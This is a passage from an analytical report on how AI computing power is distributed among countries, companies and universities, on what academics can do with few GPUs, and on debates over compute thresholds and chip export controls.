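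The governments would also have to agree on where to put the machine. EuroHPC's experience suggests the host would get extra computing time and train most of the engineers. The 2026 AI summit in New Delhi encouraged wider access to computing but did not create a shared facility. According to PIB, 92 countries and organisations adopted the summit's declaration.

A shared machine with American chips could also come under the November 2026 limit on remote access. If the machine were in Nairobi, computing time for institutions based in China, Sudan, Zimbabwe or the Democratic Republic of the Congo might count towards the 758 H100s allowed without a licence. That is about an eighth of the capacity of a machine with 6,000 H100s. It would probably be enough for the embargoed African countries, but not if Chinese universities joined on equal terms.

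## Who trains large models and what researchers do with less

A shared machine with 6,000 H100s would be a tiny part of the world's AI computing power. The *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly survey from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, puts the total at about 17.1 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, up about 3.3-fold each year since 2022. Companies own most of this computing power and train nearly all the best-known models. A typical university researcher can use about four chips at a time.

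### Computing power by country

The figure of 17.1 million comes from Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on AI development. Epoch AI estimated it from chip companies' revenue, financial disclosures and analysts' reports. This method shows who designed the chips (Nvidia accounts for over 60% of the capacity) but not where they are.

Epoch AI has a dataset on large computing clusters. In *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), Pilz, Sanders and colleagues gathered public reports on about 500 clusters from 2019 to 2025 and added up their performance. The United States had about 75% of total performance and China 15%. Companies' share rose from 40% to 80% over the period. The dataset covers only 10% to 20% of the world's capacity and misses clusters that their owners keep secret, which may understate China's share. Similarly, Woodward and Rogoyski cite an April 2026 CNAS index as finding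 that two countries control about 90% of the computing power behind the most advanced models.

In *Compute North vs. Compute South*, Oxford researchers Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins (2024) counted cloud regions, which are groups of linked data centres where customers can rent computing time. They sorted countries into three groups. "Compute North" countries have cloud chips suited to training models, "Compute South" countries have chips better suited to running them, and "Compute Desert" countries have none.

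The same researchers, Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu, then studied who controls the chips in *AI Compute Sovereignty* (2025), looking at each data centre's location, its owner's nationality and the origin of its chips. ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* reports that they found 225 cloud regions, 132 of which had AI chips. Those 132 were in 33 countries, 24 of which had chips suited to training. The Decoder's *African and South American countries are almost entirely excluded from global AI* gives the number of countries as 32 and says American companies ran 87 of the 132 regions, Chinese companies 39 and European companies 6. The November 2026 rule on chip exports also depends on a data centre's location and its owner's nationality.

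The Oxford count gives a region with a few hundred chips the same weight as one with a hundred thousand. It also leaves out machines that are not part of a public cloud, such as Alps and Isambard-AI. The OECD's *The geography of AI compute* notes that public clouds are only one of three main types of provider. Researchers can also rent chips in other countries, so the count is a better guide to which governments can regulate AI computing than to who can do research with it.

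### Notable models by country and sector

The AI Index also counts models, using Epoch AI's list of "notable" ones. Epoch AI chooses these by hand for reasons such as a new best result, historical importance or many citations. A model counts for a country if at least one of its authors works at an institution there, so some models count for more than one country. For 2025 the index lists 50 models for the United States, 30 for China, 5 for South Korea, and one each for Canada, France, Hong Kong and the United Kingdom.

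Epoch AI keeps adding older models to the list. The report used a copy from February 2026, while Stanford HAI's *Research and Development*, a web page on the same index, gives 59 American and 35 Chinese models for the same year. The ratio between the two countries hardly changes.

How far the United States leads depends on what one counts:

| What was counted | United States | China | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
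| Performance of known AI clusters, 2025 | 75% | 15% | 5 |
| Cloud regions with AI chips, by owner | 87 | 39 | 2.2 |
| Data centres of all kinds, 2025 | 5,427 | 449 | 12 |
| Notable AI models, 2025 | 50 | 30 | 1.7 |

The number of data centres is the least useful measure because it ignores their size, and it puts Germany, with 529, ahead of China. Cluster performance is the closest to what a developer needs for training. China's smaller gap in models could mean that its developers get more out of each chip, but the list also counts small and huge models equally.

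Companies produced 87 of the 95 notable models of 2025, universities produced one on their own, and companies and universities produced five together. Tsinghua University contributed to four models, so it must have made at least three of them with partners outside academia. These figures leave little doubt that universities now seldom build a well-known model by themselves. However, a notable model is not necessarily large, and a university model can be useful without making the list.

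### How universities fell behind

Universities once built most large models. In *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning*, Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues (2024) examined 650 notable models and called a model large if its training compute was in the top quarter among models of its time. Academic laboratories produced about 65% of the large models in the early 2010s and about 10% in the early 2020s. By 2022, teams made up only of company researchers were producing 81%.

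The study also compared the hardware described in 2,333 papers from NeurIPS 2021, a leading AI conference. Teams with company members reported hardware that was on average five times as powerful as academic teams' hardware, and about 30% of them had better equipment than the best-equipped academic teams. Besiroglu and colleagues attribute the gap only partly to money. They add that universities seldom employ the engineers that a large cluster requires, and that they study a wider range of questions, many of which need little computing.

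An earlier study, *The De-democratization of AI* (Ahmed and Wahed, 2020), also found a divide among universities. It analysed 171,394 papers from 57 computer science conferences. After 2012, when deep learning (the training of neural networks with many layers) suddenly began to work well, large technology companies and the 50 highest-ranked universities increased their presence at the main AI conferences, while other universities lost ground.

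All this happened before the United States limited chip exports, and much of it happened in countries that the limits never covered.

### What academics have

*$100K or 100 Days* (Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues, 2024), the best-known survey of academic hardware, surveyed 50 researchers, mostly doctoral students, at 35 institutions in April 2024. It was advertised on social media and by word of mouth, so the sample may not be typical. Respondents could usually use four GPUs for days at a time. About 85% had no budget for cloud computing, and 41% said their institution's cluster could not spread one job over several servers. Only 17% pre-trained models, all with fewer than a billion parameters.

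People still rely on these figures. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (November 2026), for example, uses the same survey to describe academic access to compute. Newer studies have larger samples, but they measure the compute researchers used for published papers, not the compute they had available.

*The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (Hao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) surveys 34,828 papers that eight conferences accepted between 2022 and 2024. Of these, 5,889 were about foundation models, the large general-purpose models that developers adapt to many uses. The median paper used four GPUs, but a few projects used so many that the mean was 46. Only 13.3% of the papers dealt with pre-training, and these used significantly more GPUs than the rest.

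Papers often understate the hardware used to produce them. Hao and colleagues also surveyed 229 authors, and for 140 papers they could compare the published number of GPUs with the number the author gave in the survey. In 46% of these cases, the author had used more GPUs than the paper reported, partly for experiments that were left out of the paper.

The most recent figures, which are for language research, come from *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* (Chen, Bao and colleagues, 2026). The study covers 13,921 papers from three conferences between 2020 and 2025, and measures the combined peak speed of the largest set of GPUs each paper reported. The median rose from 91 trillion operations per second in 2020 to 1,248 trillion in 2025, the peak speed of four A100s or about 1.3 H100s.

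That is nearly 14 times as much in five years. According to *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?*, the training compute of notable models has been doubling about every five months, which would multiply it by about 4,000 over five years. The comparison is rough because the first figure measures computing speed and the second measures total compute, but longer training runs could explain only a small part of the difference.

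### Research with small amounts of compute

Much AI research does not involve training a large model. *Envisioning National Resources for Artificial Intelligence Research* (2024), an NSF workshop report, predicts that few researchers will need hundreds of GPUs for weeks but that many will need four to eight. The numbers in this table come from measurements by Khandelwal and colleagues and from the example models used earlier.

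| Hardware | What a group can do |
| --- | --- |
| One gaming card with 24 gigabytes of memory | Run and examine a 7-billion-parameter model, or adapt it by training a small set of added parameters |
| 4 A100s for 18 days | Pre-train a model with 1 billion parameters on about 300 billion tokens |
| 8 H100s for 32 days | Pre-train a model with 7 billion parameters on about 300 billion tokens |
| 512 H100s for 5 days | Pre-train the 7-billion-parameter example on 2 trillion tokens |
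| 4,096 H100s for 45 days | Pre-train the 70-billion-parameter example |

**Studying and adapting existing models.** Researchers can record what happens in each layer of an open-weight model as it answers a question, or change some of its parameters and see how the answers change. A closed model used over the internet normally returns only text. Hao and colleagues found that Meta's open-weight Llama models were the most widely used in the papers they studied.

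Even a fully downloadable model limits what researchers can study. To find out whether a model learned a false belief from one kind of website, a researcher needs to know what text it was trained on, and ideally needs to train it again without the text from those websites. Few developers make this possible. According to the AI Index, 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025 were released without their training code, and only four had code under a fully open licence.

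**Training small models and extrapolating.** A group that cannot afford a large training run can do several small ones and estimate what would happen at a larger scale. Researchers often use a formula from a 2022 paper by Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind:

loss = E + A ÷ N^α + B ÷ D^β

Loss measures how badly the model predicts the next token. N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and text. The researchers estimate E, A, B, α and β from the small runs. Hoffmann and colleagues trained more than 400 models and concluded that about 20 training tokens per parameter gives the lowest loss for a fixed amount of compute. They then trained Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, which beat a model with four times as many parameters trained with about the same compute.

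At 20 tokens per parameter, the usual formula for training compute becomes 6 × N × 20N, or 120 × N^2. Doubling the size of the model therefore costs four times as much. A series of models with 100, 200, 400 and 800 million parameters takes:

120 × (10^8)^2 × (1 + 4 + 16 + 64) ≈ 1.0 × 10^20 FLOP

That is about 72 H100-hours if the chips run at 40% of their peak speed. A student could compare ten ways of choosing training data in about 720 hours, roughly half of what an American Explore award initially provides. Small models tend to use the chips less efficiently, so the actual hours would be higher.

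Small models give useful but not dependable predictions about larger ones. In 2025 the Allen Institute for AI, an American non-profit, published DataDecide, a set of models trained on 25 different collections of text. In about 80% of comparisons between two collections, the one that produced the better model at 150 million parameters also did so at a billion. An error rate of about one in five is high for a sevenfold increase in size, and going to 70 billion parameters is a far larger increase.

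Checking other people's predictions can take even less computing power. In 2024, Besiroglu and other researchers used almost none to recover the data behind one of Hoffmann and colleagues' charts and fit the formula again. They found that the published estimates fitted the data poorly and that the stated margins of error were implausibly narrow.

**Experiments that need full pre-training.** Smaller experiments can't answer some questions, such as whether a new design still works at full size or how a rare kind of text affects a large model. Khandelwal and colleagues give the example of CLIP, an image model that OpenAI released in 2021. Researchers at first credited much of its success to the mathematical objective used to train it. Controlled experiments showed about three years later that this was an exaggeration. The delay was partly because few groups outside companies can run such experiments.

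Better software makes more of these training runs possible. Khandelwal and colleagues tested nearly 3,000 combinations of hardware and settings. The best settings they found would cut the time to train Pythia-1B on four A100s from 41 days with ordinary settings to 18. They timed a few steps of each run and extrapolated, so the estimates leave out crashes and failed attempts. They also chose models trained on relatively little text. The 7-billion-parameter example in this report uses almost seven times as many tokens as the Pythia model of about the same size.

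The NSF workshop estimated that few researchers need hundreds of GPUs. This may be an underestimate, because people seldom plan experiments they cannot run. In Khandelwal and colleagues' survey, two thirds of respondents rated their satisfaction with their clusters at three out of five or lower, and most wanted to run more expensive experiments.

### Compute and influence

Researchers with more GPUs write somewhat more influential papers. Chen and colleagues found that the 20% of papers with the most powerful hardware accounted for 84% to 90% of reported computing power but only 27% to 32% of citations. Among papers on the same topic from the same year, they estimate that ten times as much hardware is associated with a rise of 3.5 percentile points in citation ranking. Hardware explained less than 1% of the differences in ranking between papers.

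Chen and colleagues warn that this does not show cause and effect. Only 38.5% of the papers gave both the type and the number of GPUs. The study also covers only accepted conference papers, so it leaves out experiments that nobody attempted for lack of chips. It is good evidence that a group can do influential work with a few GPUs, but weak evidence that more GPUs would not change what researchers choose to study.

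### Do open-weight models close the gap?

Open-weight models have become very capable. Stanford HAI's *Inside the AI Index* reports that in March 2026 the best American model was only 2.7% ahead of the best Chinese one. Chinese companies publish the weights of many of their leading models. In July, the Chinese company Moonshot AI presented Kimi K3, an open-weight model with 2.8 trillion parameters.

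Harder tests show a larger gap. Woodward and Rogoyski describe an assessment of Kimi K3's hacking ability by the British and American governments' AI testing institutes. In one test, models had to exploit 41 known flaws in a widely used piece of software. Kimi K3 never ran its own code on the target, the most serious kind of success, while the best closed models did so for about 20 of the flaws. It completed a simulated attack on a company network in one of ten attempts, compared with six or seven for the strongest closed models. These results cover only hacking, and ordinary users would not get the same results from the closed models, because the institutes had switched off those models' safeguards to measure their full ability.

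The other problem is hardware. The table shows the minimum memory for Kimi K3's parameters and how many H100s would hold it.

| Task | Bytes per parameter | Memory | H100s |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Run the model, heavily compressed | 0.5 | 1.4 terabytes | 18 |
| Run the model at 16 bits | 2 | 5.6 terabytes | 70 |
| Fine-tune all its parameters | 16 | 45 terabytes | 560 |

Even the compressed version needs three servers with eight H100s each, which would cost around $900,000. Renting the 24 chips for a week at $2 an hour each would cost about $8,000, so a group with a modest grant could do a short study. Fine-tuning the whole model would take more H100s than there are in DeltaAI, one of the main American machines for academic AI. Methods that train only a small set of added parameters need far less memory, but the chips still have to hold the whole model.

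Open weights close much of the gap for people who want to use a strong model. They also help researchers who study how finished models behave, although most academics will have to work with models much smaller than Kimi K3. They help little with research on pre-training, because the developer has already chosen the text, the design and the training method.

Small models can also improve a great deal without more parameters. The AI Index reports that Olmo 3.1 Think 32B, from the Allen Institute for AI, does about as well as xAI's Grok 4 on several tests despite having nearly 90 times fewer parameters. The institute put much of its effort into removing duplicates from the training data and choosing better text. A university could learn from this method, though the model is still more than four times the size of the 7-billion-parameter example.

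### Training compute as a measure of ability

Results like Olmo's are central to Sara Hooker's argument against compute thresholds. In *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), she argues that the relationship between training compute and ability changes too quickly for a fixed number to identify risky models. One of her examples is Falcon 180B, a 2023 model that the much smaller Llama 3 8B outperformed a year later. By the usual formula, Falcon took about 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP to train and Llama about 7.2 × 10^23, less than a fifth as much.

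Hooker also points out that developers can improve a model after pre-training, for example by letting it use tools or reason for longer before it answers. A count of training operations misses much of this. If governments use thresholds at all, she recommends that they adjust them as models change and combine compute with other measures of risk.

In *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler recommend using compute as a first filter to decide which models regulators should examine more closely, but not as the sole basis for deciding what a developer has to do. They accept that compute is an imperfect measure of risk. But more compute generally makes models more capable, and developers can estimate the amount before training starts. A high threshold also exempts most developers.

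Hooker's position is closer to Heim and Koessler's than it seems, since both reject compute as the final test of whether a model is dangerous. Hooker's objection is stronger against a law that relies on a compute threshold alone, while Heim and Koessler's defence works only if somebody examines the models above the threshold.

Neither paper is mainly about rationing chips, and their arguments apply differently to it. An export official cannot test a model that does not exist yet, so a refusal is more final than a first filter, which is followed by closer review. Case-by-case licensing is closer to what Heim and Koessler have in mind than a presumption of denial, because it gives officials much more room to consider the buyer and what the chips are for. Heim and Koessler also prefer a high threshold, which counts against the November 2026 requirement that a Brazilian university get a licence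 for a single server.

If Hooker is right, a limit on chips cannot keep a country below a particular level of AI ability for long, although the country may still trail rivals that have more chips and equally good methods. Limiting chips makes more sense as a way to delay competitors than as a way to deny them a dangerous ability.

### Separating thresholds from money and talent

The gap between American and Chinese computing power has several possible causes. Quartz, citing the AI Index, reports that private investment in AI was $285.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China. The comparison understates Chinese spending, because government funds have put an estimated $184 billion into Chinese AI companies since 2000. Still, American companies would probably own more chips than Chinese companies even without export controls.

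David Feith, who argues for strict export controls in a piece for the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, cites a range for Huawei's 2026 production that goes up to about 570,000 H100-equivalents. That is only 3% of the world's total at the end of 2025, so limits on chip imports very likely reduce China's computing power. It is harder to tell how much they reduce its research.

Zhou, Pan and Ke (2026), in *The AI research space shapes country academic performance*, sorted 494,311 AI papers from 1990 to 2021 into 150 topics and found that a country was more likely to become strong in a topic if it was already strong in related ones. China had specialised in computer vision by the 2000s. If Chinese researchers publish a lot on vision today and less on very large language models, export controls may not be the reason.

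Political tension can change research even without limits on chips. *Building a Wall Around Science* (Flynn, Glennon and colleagues, 2024) found that ethnically Chinese graduate students became 16% less likely to enter American doctoral programmes between 2016 and 2019, years before the first chip thresholds. Chinese scientists also cited American work less. A study of the chip rules has to separate their effects from this longer-running decline in contact.

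Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026), in *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*, come closest to measuring how the rules affect AI development. They counted how often people copied projects to work on them on GitHub, a website where programmers share code, in the five weeks before and after four American policy decisions. For projects related to language models, the weekly average rose by 0.143 copies per project among users they classed as Chinese and by 0.012 among those they classed as American. They also compared these changes with those for other kinds of software to remove general trends on the site.

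The design is sensible, but the data are weak. Jin and colleagues guessed users' locations from the time of day and assigned every hour up to 17 to China. If those hours are in universal time, which GitHub's public records use, the Chinese group includes the whole European working day and the American morning. One of the four decisions was the CHIPS Act, which mainly subsidised American chip factories. Another was the December 2024 rule, and DeepSeek released V3 within five weeks of it. That release alone could have caused a burst of copying.

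The same study found that Chinese researchers wrote more papers on saving compute and memory after the 2022 limits. This fits DeepSeek's account of how it coped with slower chips. However, the study compared the number of these papers in each country, not their share of the country's AI research, so China's number could have risen faster simply because its AI research was growing faster overall.

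Studies of companies have better data but examine a different policy, the Entity List. Zhang, Lee and Lou (2025), in *The Impact of U.S. Entity List on Enterprise Innovation in China*, compared publicly traded Chinese companies from 2017 to 2022 and found that those on the Entity List applied for more patents and spent more on research. Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa (2026) found that being put on the list reduced companies' revenue, employment and assets. Both findings could be true, since a company that loses its suppliers may shrink while it tries to invent replacements. Neither study measured how limits on chip performance affect universities.

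None of these studies isolates the effect of a compute threshold on research. Computing grants offer a better chance to do so. The British open access call allowed a partial lottery among projects of similar quality. If the organisers used it, researchers could compare what the winners and losers published over the next few years, because random selection would have evened out most differences in wealth and talent. In Canada, researchers could compare groups just above and just below the minimum request, before and after it rose in 2024, though some groups may have enlarged their requests to qualify, which would complicate the comparison.

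The November 2026 rule could provide similar evidence on export controls. Brazilian universities now need a licence to buy even one server of advanced chips, while universities in Mexico and Argentina do not. A study could follow purchases, model releases and papers in the three countries from well before the rule to several years after. It would also need to record how much computing time researchers rented, because a Brazilian group that could not buy chips might do the same work on an American company's cloud.
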